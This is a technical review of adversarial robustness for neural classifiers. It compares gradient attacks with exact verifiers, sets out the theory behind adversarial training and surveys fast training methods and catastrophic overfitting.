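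### Why the radius shrinks slowly

The number of tests needed for a given radius is called a covering number. If an adversary can change each of $d$ numbers by up to $\epsilon$, and distance means the largest change to any one number, covering the box to within $r$ takes

$$\lceil \epsilon / r \rceil^{d}$$

tests, where the brackets mean rounding up. Halving the radius multiplies the number of tests by about $2^d$.

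| Adjustable numbers | Tests for radius $\epsilon/2$ | Tests for radius $\epsilon/10$ | Best radius with a million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | $\epsilon/1{,}000{,}000$ |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | $\epsilon/100$ |
| 10 | 1,024 | $10^{10}$ | $\epsilon/3$ |
| 25 | about 34 million | $10^{25}$ | $\epsilon$ |
| 3,072 | about $10^{925}$ | $10^{3072}$ | $\epsilon$ |

With 25 adjustable numbers, a million tests give the same radius as testing only the original input. This is because any two corners of the box differ by $2\epsilon$ in at least one number, so no test can be closer than $\epsilon$ to both, and bringing the radius below $\epsilon$ takes at least one test per corner. For a small colour photograph, no feasible number of tests improves this bound.

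Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari reach a similar conclusion for paraphrases. They approximate the possible rewordings of a sentence as movements in $q$ directions, with a limit on how much the meaning may change. If the tested paraphrases cover the space to within a tenth of that limit, a failed search certifies robustness up to 80% of the limit. But the number of random paraphrases needed to cover the space to within $\delta$ grows like $\delta^{-q} \log(1/\delta)$. In some of their experiments $q$ was 32, so for $\delta = 0.1$, $\delta^{-q}$ alone is $10^{32}$.

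If the model responds almost linearly to small rewordings, a formula gives the most damaging direction, and the tester only has to search along that line. This shortcut fails where the linear approximation is poor, and the tester would need to compute a new direction for a model with a different final layer.

### Attacks compared with exact answers

Verifiers can avoid testing so many inputs by using the network's internal structure. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the search for an error becomes a standard linear problem. But there can be too many on-off combinations to check them all, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

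In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier to find the smallest change to a digit that makes a network give it a chosen wrong label. The verifier repeatedly checked whether such a change existed within a given distance, until it had located the minimum to within 0.001. They compared this minimum with the smallest change that a gradient attack found. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden units, and they tried nine wrong labels for each of ten digits.

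On average, the attack came within about 12% of the true minimum. For an ordinary network, the smallest changes the attack found averaged 0.042 per pixel, while those the verifier found averaged 0.038. For an adversarially trained version, the averages were 0.211 and 0.193. The relative gap was similar for both networks, which suggests that adversarial training made the network more robust, rather than just harder for this attack to fool.

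Individual results were less reassuring, because in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Taking random steps before the attack did not help much, although a small step towards the true minimum did. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for others, so the nine target labels were not nine independent tests.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that their results support the idea of PGD as a universal first-order adversary. The average agreement does support it, at least for a tiny network. But the averages above include only the cases the verifier finished, which were 38 of 90 on the ordinary network and 81 of 90 on the adversarially trained one.

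Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, obtained exact answers for the full set of 10,000 test digits on some larger networks. Their method gives a ReLU an on-off variable $a$. If the ReLU's input $x$ is between $l$ and $u$, its output $y$ must satisfy

$$y \le x - l(1-a), \quad y \ge x, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \ge 0, \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

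Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = x$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. A ReLU doesn't need the variable $a$ if the bounds $l$ and $u$ show that it stays on or stays off for every allowed image. The solver then searches for an allowed image that gives a wrong label the highest score, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

The table covers four networks of the same design, each trained to resist a different size of change. The last column counts only digits that the network classified correctly before the attack.

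| Largest change per pixel | Error, unaltered | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Share of vulnerable digits that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD's error rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the exact one at the smallest limit, but almost 10 points too low at the largest. More restarts would presumably have narrowed the gap.

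Tjeng and colleagues also found that a single run of PGD usually succeeded when a small change was enough to fool the network, but its success rate dropped sharply when the smallest damaging change was close to the limit. They warned that someone could exploit this by training a network whose errors all lie near the edge of the box, where Zhou and colleagues later planted errors.

### What verifiers still leave undecided

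Verifiers have improved since 2017, and an annual competition compares them. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. One set of problems in 2026 came from six image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. For each classifier, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images.

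Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that 2,994 of the 60,000 checks remained undecided. Those checks alone took about 35 days of computing time. The true robust accuracy is between the share of images proved robust and the share either proved robust or left undecided.

| Images and largest change | Network | Proved robust | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
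|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

The remaining uncertainty is little more than a percentage point for changes of up to 8/255, but for changes of up to 2/255 it is too large to tell which of the two networks is more robust. The wide network has fewer proofs of robustness but could have the higher true accuracy.

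Verifiers can also be wrong. Three of the four programs that Zhou and colleagues tested declared some inputs robust despite the planted errors. Two of them did so because they shared a piece of software that relied on a false assumption about one type of layer. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave an incorrect answer or reported an error without a valid example of it at least once. An unfinished program accounted for 955 of these cases. α,β-CROWN accounted for one and solved 3,164 problems.

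Rounding is another difficulty because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds its numbers. An input very close to the threshold for an error may therefore fall on either side. The 2026 competition accepted reported errors that missed the threshold by at most 0.0001, but did not use them to reject another program's proof.

### From small networks to large ones

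Attacks may not match exact answers as closely on large networks as they do on small ones, partly because exact answers are available only for unusual networks. The network that Tjeng and colleagues trained for changes of up to 0.1 had 4,804 ReLUs, but for a typical digit only about 121 of them could switch on or off within the box, and verification took 3.5 seconds per digit. When they trained the same design on PGD examples, about 546 ReLUs could switch and verification took 136 seconds.

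For that second network, PGD found an error rate of 4.10%, while the verifier showed that the true rate was between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD could therefore have missed anywhere from about 3% to 43% of the errors. Most networks that testers evaluate with PGD are more like this one than the easily verified one, because they were not trained to be easy to verify.

A tester can sometimes make a network easier to verify by simplifying it. For another digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues could only narrow the worst-case error to between 14.4% and 30.8%. After they set most of the network's weights to zero, the range shrank to 15.0–18.3%. But this range applies only to the simplified network, and the original might be more or less robust.

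Competition problems involve similar compromises. The 2026 set included image transformers, but they had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly. The problems' designers kept only images that were still unsettled after 1,000 restarts of PGD had found no error and a quick attempt at a proof had failed. The set also included a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for that network let the adversary change only one pixel.

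Attacks might do better or worse on large networks than on the small ones in these comparisons. A larger network has more ReLUs that can switch, which can create more separate peaks in the loss. But training might make those peaks similar in height, as Mądry and colleagues found for the peaks around ten images. Without exact answers for large networks, comparisons on small networks can't show how much attacks miss on the large ones.

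## Does a stronger training adversary give a more robust model?

Training aims to make the model more robust, whereas testing aims to find the true worst-case loss, so a search that misses the worst input might still produce a useful training update. In the experiments above, searching harder during training made models more robust to image rotations and synonym swaps, but training on single program edits also gave some protection against five edits in a row.

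### The case for searching harder

The theoretical argument rests on Danskin's theorem, a result from 1966. Write the worst-case loss of one input as

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y).$$

Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course, gives the conditions. The perturbation set must be compact, which any finite set is, and so is the box around a photograph. The loss must be continuous, and its gradient with respect to the parameters must exist and vary continuously with both the parameters and the altered input. If there is then a single worst input $x^*$,

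$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*, y).$$

The trainer can find the worst input, hold it fixed, and compute the gradient as in ordinary training. The worst input may move a little when the parameters change, but near a maximum a small move barely changes the loss.

Suppose a model has one parameter, currently $\theta = 1$, and the perturbation set has two members, A and B. The loss is $(\theta - 3)^2$ on A and $\theta^2$ on B. The table shows one update with a learning rate of 0.1.

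| | $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| After training on A | 1.4 | 2.56 | 1.96 | 2.56 |
| After training on B | 0.8 | 4.84 | 0.64 | 4.84 |

When a full search finds A, the update lowers the worst-case loss. If a weak search returns B instead, the update raises the worst-case loss, even though the loss the trainer sees falls from 1.00 to 0.64.

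Real networks don't meet these conditions. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for losses with kinks, but that version still needs at least one true worst input, which attacks rarely find. A wrongly chosen input can have a gradient of zero, which stops training.

Mądry and colleagues answer that the input PGD finds is the worst one in some smaller perturbation set, so the theorem holds for that set. They add that if the input is a real error, the update at least lowers the loss there. This is true, but the guarantee is weak. In the example, B is the worst input in a set that contains only B, and training on it raised the worst-case loss over the full set.

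### When several inputs tie for worst

The full theorem also covers ties. If $S^*(\theta)$ contains all the worst inputs, the rate at which the worst-case loss changes in a direction $d$ is

$$D_d\,\varphi(\theta) = \max_{x' \in S^*(\theta)} \langle d, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x', y) \rangle.$$

A direction therefore has a negative rate only if it lowers the loss on every tied input. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that stepping against the gradient at a single worst input can fail to lower the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. This disproved a corollary by Mądry and colleagues, which said that such a step lowers the worst-case loss as long as the gradient isn't zero.

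Cevher, a co-author, teaches the point with a small counterexample. The loss is $\theta\delta$, and the adversary chooses $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ gives a loss of 0, so every $\delta$ is a worst case. If the search returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1 and the update moves $\theta$ to $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This raises the worst-case loss from 0 to $\eta$.

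Zero was already the best value in that case, but the same thing can happen where improvement is possible. Suppose a model has two parameters, and inputs A and B tie for the highest loss, with gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. A small step against A's gradient changes the loss on A by $-5\eta$ and the loss on B by $+3\eta$, so the worst case gets worse. A step against $(1, 0)$ would have lowered both losses by $\eta$.

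Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for such a step. It collects several near-worst inputs, with gradients $g_1, \ldots, g_M$, and finds the weighted average with the smallest length:

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\lVert \sum_{m} \alpha_m g_m \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1.$$

In the example the weights are one half each, which gives $(1, 0)$.

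Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near ties seem to be common. In Cevher's slides *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, attacks from different starting points ended at clearly different perturbations with almost the same loss, much like the clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues found. In a near tie, a step must be very small to lower the worst case. If the loss on A is 0.01 higher than on B, the step against A's gradient lowers the worst case only when $\eta$ is below about 0.0033.

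This apparently doesn't matter much for real training. On small photographs, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi made robustness rise faster than PGD early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales a network's internal signals). PGD still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which are very common, and they say current theory can't explain why. Cevher concedes in a lecture that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

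One possible reason is that later updates repair the damage. After the step on A in the example, B has the higher loss, so the next search returns B. If the gradients have hardly changed, the two steps together lower both losses by $2\eta$.

However, when the adversary and the model take turns making their best possible reply to each other, the process may never settle. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this can happen even for a linear classifier, although a robust solution exists.

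Training could cycle if the model were completely refitted after each attack. Suppose a feature is 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and the adversary can shift it by 0.3. If the model classifies positive values as cats, the adversary moves cats to −0.2 and dogs to 0.2. A model refitted to those examples classifies negative values as cats, so the adversary moves cats to 0.4 and dogs to −0.4, and the next model classifies positive values as cats again. A robust model would ignore the feature. Ordinary adversarial training takes only a small step after each attack, which should dampen the cycle.

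### The highest loss may not be an error

Even an exact search can return an unhelpful input if it maximises the wrong quantity. The trainer wants a low error rate, but the error rate has no useful gradient, so both sides of the min-max problem use cross-entropy as a surrogate. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) traces some of the failures of adversarial training to this substitution.

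Using cross-entropy in place of the error is sound for the trainer. Cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is never less than the error (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), so lowering it limits errors. But the adversary's goal is to increase errors, and raising an upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily raise the error itself, as in the example of the cat picture near the start of the report.

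With $K$ labels, a classifier can be either right or wrong at any loss between $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and $\ln K$. This range widens as the number of labels grows, since $\ln K$ is 2.30 for ten labels and 6.91 for a thousand.

Robey and colleagues' alternative, BETA (best targeted attack), gives the adversary and the trainer different objectives. For each wrong label $j$, the adversary looks for the allowed input that maximises $f_j(x') - f_y(x')$, the score of that label minus the score of the correct one. It keeps the input with the largest difference over all $j$, and the trainer then minimises cross-entropy on that input. An exact search finds a misclassified input whenever the perturbation set contains one. But BETA needs a separate search for each wrong label, which means nine per image on CIFAR-10.

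### Robust overfitting

Danskin's theorem is about the loss on training inputs, and a model can become robust on those without becoming robust on new ones. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test inputs peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on training inputs continues to rise. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter documented the effect in 2020 and found that stopping training at the peak could match the gains of nearly all the then-recent refinements of adversarial training.

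Robust accuracy can be much higher on training inputs than on test inputs. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 models, includes a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with PGD. Under a 20-step attack, its robust accuracy was 49.5% on test images and 25 percentage points higher on training images.

They offer a theoretical reason, building on earlier work. A small change in the parameters can make a different input the worst one, and the gradient of the worst-case loss then jumps. In the two-parameter example it would jump from $(1, 2)$ to $(1, -2)$. The worst-case loss is therefore only approximately smooth:

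$$\lVert \nabla \varphi(\theta_2) - \nabla \varphi(\theta_1) \rVert \le \beta \lVert \theta_2 - \theta_1 \rVert + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ now stands for the size of the jump. Their upper limit on the gap between training and test loss has a term for these jumps, which grows with the number of training steps and doesn't vanish with more training data. This is only a limit on how large the gap can be, so it fits robust overfitting without proving that jumps cause it.

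### Training with more steps

Cevher's results help separate the effects of overfitting, the adversary's objective and the number of steps. Each CIFAR-10 model was tested against a single gradient step, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA with 10 steps, and Auto-PGD. No one attack was strongest on every model, so the last two columns use the lowest figure from any attack.

| Training method | Unaltered images, at peak | 10-step PGD, at peak | Lowest accuracy, at peak | Lowest accuracy, end of training |
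|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 46.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 47.9% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 49.1% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 44.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

TRADES and MART still use a gradient attack but change the training loss. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for original and altered images. MART does the same but gives more weight to images the model gets wrong.

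With ten steps, BETA ended training almost 5 points ahead of PGD, mostly because it hardly overfitted. At their peaks, the two were 0.7 points apart. Someone who saves the model at its peak would get nearly the same robustness from PGD, with one search per image instead of nine.

Raising BETA from 5 steps to 20 improved accuracy by 5.9 points under 10-step PGD, but by only 3.8 points on the lowest figures. Going from 10 steps to 20 added 4.3 points under 10-step PGD but only 1.0 on the lowest figures, so most of the apparent benefit disappeared under better attacks. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images by more than 3 points. MART's lead over PGD training shrank from 2.3 points to 1.2 under the better attacks, and TRADES's lead of 1.1 points disappeared, though differences of about a point could be due to chance.

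Gains from other changes to training also shrink under stronger attacks. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, still train with 10-step PGD but add a small module that rescales the network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20-step PGD but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack, a gain about a third as large. Two modules from 2021 that they also tested raised accuracy by 0.9 and 2.2 points under 20-step PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack.

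Sometimes the whole measured gain in robustness is false. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts DDi, among other methods, to text classifiers, found that adversarial training can accidentally produce models with extremely unrealistic confidence. This disrupts the attacks' search and can make a model look up to three times as robust as it is. Testers can avoid this by rescaling the model's confidence before attacking. With that correction, training with the scores divided by a large constant still improved robustness to unseen attacks, without any extra search.

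### Weaker attacks on purpose

Some researchers have argued that training shouldn't always use the strongest attack. In 2019 Yisen Wang and colleagues measured how close each attack came to a local maximum of the model's loss. They concluded that attacks close to a maximum are important late in training but unnecessary early on, when they may even reduce the final robustness. Their method starts with rough attacks and gradually moves to ones closer to a maximum.

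Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues went further in 2020 and trained on inputs that the model only just misclassifies. Their attack stops soon after it produces an error. Among the five candidates at the start of the report, it would select B, with a loss of 0.80, over E, with a loss of 2.30. Their reasoning was that fitting the most extreme errors can distort the model's decisions elsewhere and so reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. The BETA results are consistent with this, since accuracy on unaltered images fell with each increase in the number of steps.

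Later methods vary the attack strength more finely. Gonçalves and colleagues mention one that adjusts the attack for each image and another that adjusts it for each label.

### One kind of change or several

A trainer can also strengthen the adversary by allowing more kinds of change. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two ways of doing this. Both run a separate attack for each type of change. For each input, the first method trains only on the attack with the highest loss, while the second trains on all of them. If an image has a loss of 0.3 under pixel changes and 1.2 under rotation, the first method trains on the rotated image and the second minimises the average loss, 0.75.

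The min-max objective implies that the first should do better against an adversary who picks the worst type. The table gives accuracy against that adversary, and then against one who can also mix the two types.

| Images and types of change | Trained on all types | Trained on the strongest type | Strongest type, under a mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: pixel box; rotations and shifts | 82.9% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
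| CIFAR-10: pixel box; rotations and shifts | 65.2% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10: pixel box; limited total change | 59.4% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Choosing the strongest type did better each time, but by less than 2 points on 1,000 test images, which is weak evidence. Both methods did far better than training on a single type. On CIFAR-10, a model trained only on the pixel box had 8.7% accuracy when the adversary could also use rotations and shifts.

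Neither method matched models trained on a single type of attack. Digit classifiers trained on one type each were 91.4% and 94.6% accurate against their own type, so a single model might have reached 91.4% against the worse of the two, but the best reached 83.8%. On CIFAR-10, both methods fitted their training data perfectly, so the shortfall there was again a failure to generalise.

Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh analysed an artificial task with one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and many weak ones, each slightly related to it. A tiny change to every feature can overturn all the weak ones, while a large change to a single feature can overturn the strong one. A model that relies on the strong feature resists the first kind of change but not the second, and a model that relies on the weak features does the reverse. They proved that no model for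 this task can beat guessing on average over the two kinds of change, though real images need not have this structure.

Another result gives more reason to doubt that extra gradient steps will fix training. Tramèr and Boneh trained digit classifiers against three kinds of attack at once, which limited the change to each pixel, the total change, and the Euclidean distance, respectively. The models learned the pixel thresholds that Mądry and colleagues had suspected in their own network. Those thresholds resist small changes to each pixel, but they only hide the gradient from the other two attacks. Accuracy was just 52% when the tests included attacks that don't use gradients.

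A low training loss did not indicate robustness. A model trained only on the pixel box had a lower loss under gradient attacks of the other two types than models trained specifically against those attacks, although only the latter were actually robust to them. When a search relies on gradients, a model can lower its training loss by making the search fail, and running the same search for more steps may not correct this. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or using certified bounds, both of which require a lot of computation.

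The mixed attacks in the last column split the allowance between two types, for example half the usual rotation and half the usual pixel change. Mixing pixel changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by 21 points on digits and 10 on CIFAR-10, but mixing the two kinds of pixel limit lowered it by only 3. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this difference. Against a linear classifier, a mixture of pixel limits is no stronger than the more damaging of the two alone, and networks are roughly linear close to an image.

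A model that has to resist combinations therefore needs to be trained on them. Hsiung and colleagues use their composed image changes for both attacks and training. Danskin's theorem still applies when the order of the changes is a discrete choice, because it allows any compact set. But the search has to find the worst order as well as the worst strengths.

### Adversaries compared with random noise

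A model that only needs to withstand ordinary disturbances might be trained on random changes instead of an adversary's. *PRBench* tested this with pixel noise. It measured the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after random noise was added. The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 network, with noise of up to 0.03 (the size used in training) or 0.12 per pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

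| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Answers kept, noise 0.03 | Answers kept, noise 0.12 | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
| One random change per image | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
| Worst of many random changes (CVaR) | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 99.6% | 94.6% | 25 |
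| Centre of the largest error region | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |

Random sampling gave no protection against an adversary, even when the trainer concentrated on the draws with the highest losses. The CVaR model's accuracy fell to zero under a 20-step attack with a different loss, though it had been 33.5% under 20-step PGD. It also took twice as long to train as the PGD model. Worst-of-ten training worked much better for rotations and shifts, where there are only three parameters to sample.

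The method in the last row runs PGD from several starting points and picks the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors, since removing that region should help most against random noise. It searches far more than ordinary PGD training and takes five times as long. It did 2 points worse against AutoAttack, but slightly more of its predictions stayed the same under noise, and it was more accurate on unaltered images.

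Based on results like these, Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise, because adversarial training already makes models robust to it. But their measure excludes images that the model gets wrong even when unaltered, and adversarial training produces more of those. Multiplying the share of correct answers kept under noise by the accuracy on unaltered images gives a fairer comparison. At a noise level of 0.03, the model trained on one random change per image scores about 93%, against 84% for the PGD-trained model. It still leads at 0.08, by about 86% to 82%. The PGD-trained model leads only at noise levels well beyond what either model saw in training, by about 81% to 78% at 0.10 and 80% to 66% at 0.12.

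## Reducing the cost of search during training

Adversarial training is expensive mainly because it runs an attack at every update. Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass each time an image comes up. PGD needs another such pair for every step, so with $S$ steps per run and $R$ runs from different random starts, each image takes

$$1 + S \times R$$

pairs of passes per update. If $R$ is more than one, the attack also needs a forward pass per run to compare the results. The table shows the totals for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 over 100 epochs (full passes over the data).

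| Training | Pairs per image and epoch | Pairs in 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 5 million |
| PGD, 10 steps, 1 run | 11 | 55 million |
| PGD, 10 steps, 10 runs | 101 | 505 million |

Measured times grow more slowly than these counts. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025), training a network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs took 0.57 hours without an attack and 2.34 hours with ten-step PGD, about 4 times as long rather than 11 times. The attack's passes are probably faster because they don't need gradients for the parameters. Each step added about 0.18 hours, so training with ten runs of ten steps would take about 18 hours.

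Testers can use many restarts because they go through the images only once. Twenty runs of 40 steps on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take 8 million forward-backward pairs, about a seventh of the total for PGD training with one run. Trainers also need restarts less, because each image gets a new random start every epoch. Extra runs within one update add little on a model that is already robust. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) reports that going from one run of 40-step PGD to ten lowered such a model's accuracy only from 52.2% to 51.9%.

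### One gradient step from a random start

Training with a single gradient step takes two forward-backward passes per update instead of 11. But Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a model can achieve a low loss against that step either by becoming robust or by masking its gradients, which it does by bending its loss surface near each image.

An ImageNet classifier trained this way showed signs that its loss surface had bent. On an ordinary classifier, a single-step attack reached 19% of the loss reached by a multi-step attack, but on this one it reached only 7%. This classifier's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary one's, so its loss surface had not simply become flat.

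The R+FGSM attack first moves the image to a random nearby point to leave the region where the loss surface is curved, then applies the fast gradient sign method from there.

Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter trained models with a version of this attack in 2020. In a note added that year, Tramèr and colleagues called it surprising that, with a well-chosen step size and early stopping, the models were about as robust as those trained on multi-step attacks.

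A single-step attack cannot adjust its direction or distance along the way. Suppose the loss along the step rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.70 at a distance of 4/255, then falls back to 0.30 at 8/255. With two labels, a loss of 0.70 means the model misclassifies the input. PGD with steps of 1/255 reaches the peak in four steps. A single step of 8/255 skips it and returns an input no harder than the original.

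### Sharing passes between the attack and the model

One backward pass can compute gradients for both the parameters and the pixels. Ali Shafahi and colleagues used this in 2019 for "free" adversarial training, which trains on each batch several times in a row. Each repeat takes one forward and one backward pass. The parameter gradient updates the model, and the pixel gradient updates the perturbation, which carries over to the next repeat. With eight repeats per batch and an eighth as many epochs, the total number of passes is the same as for ordinary training.

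The perturbation is always slightly out of date, because its latest step used the gradient from before the model's latest update. Early repeats also use a weak attack, since the search has had little time to adapt to the new images. The model also makes eight updates in a row on the same few images, so consecutive updates use less varied data than in ordinary training.

### Reusing earlier perturbations

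A trainer can also store each image's perturbation and start from it in the next epoch. FGSM-PGI, which Xiaojun Jia and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this and adds one gradient step each epoch. After ten epochs, an image's perturbation may have had ten steps, although each update required only one. But the earlier steps were computed against older versions of the model, and starting from a stored perturbation explores less of the box than starting from a fresh random one.

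Storing perturbations also takes memory. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured a peak of 18.6 gigabytes for FGSM-PGI on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 4.6 for single-step training from random starts. FGSM-UAP, a 2024 method, avoids most of this extra memory by storing a few perturbations that many images share, and it also peaked at 4.6 gigabytes.

MemLoss reuses old adversarial examples because, Mahdi and colleagues argue, a model can forget how to handle last epoch's examples while it learns this epoch's. It penalizes differences between the model's predictions on the original image and on its previous adversarial version, with more weight when the model gives the correct label a low probability on the old example. MemLoss still runs a full ten-step attack at every update, so it gets more use out of each search but doesn't reduce the computation each search requires.

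### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy against the single-step attack stays high or rises. Robust overfitting, by contrast, develops gradually, and the model remains robust on the training images.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 using single-step attacks without random starts, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. When Pan repeated the training and saved the model more often, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The single-step and PGD perturbations also stopped pointing in similar directions, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.82 to zero.

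In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the collapse to the attack's fixed step size. The model only has to lower its loss at the distance the attack reaches. When they tested a collapsed model with single steps of various sizes, its accuracy was high at 6/255 but much lower at 2/255, although 2/255 is the smaller change. In the example above, training would lower the loss at 8/255 and leave the peak at 4/255 in place. As the loss surface bends more, the attack weakens until the model is in effect training on unaltered images, which would explain why its accuracy on them rises.

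After a collapse, accuracy on attacked images can exceed accuracy on unaltered ones. The attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation may reveal the label to the model. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoor, where a model learns to react to a planted pattern instead of the image's real content.

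Pan's measurements also suggest why further training doesn't repair the damage. Pan interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the model lost about 70% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD. Moving the weights back would therefore have barely changed the training loss.

A weak test can miss the collapse entirely. Three-step PGD reported 86% accuracy on Pan's collapsed model.

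### Preventing the collapse

N-FGSM, a 2022 method, draws its random start from a range wider than the box and doesn't clip the result back to it. This makes the perturbations more varied without extra passes. However, some training inputs lie outside the perturbation set, so their loss is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

**Gradient alignment.** In 2020, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion added a penalty that keeps the loss surface close to linear:

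$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x + \eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is random noise. If the gradient points the same way throughout the box, a single step works well. But to minimise this penalty, the trainer has to differentiate the gradients themselves, which is slow.

**Curvature-aware step sizes.** SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, estimates where the loss peaks. Let $g$ be the gradient at the random start, $p$ the signs of its entries, and $g'$ the gradient after a step of size $\alpha$. If the loss follows a quadratic curve along the step, and the curve bends downwards, the peak is at

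$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p \cdot g' / \lVert g \rVert_1},$$

where $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $g$. In the example, the slope is 0.2 per 1/255 at the start and −0.2 after a step of 8/255. The ratio is −1, so $\alpha^*$ is 8/255 divided by 2, which is exactly where the peak lies.

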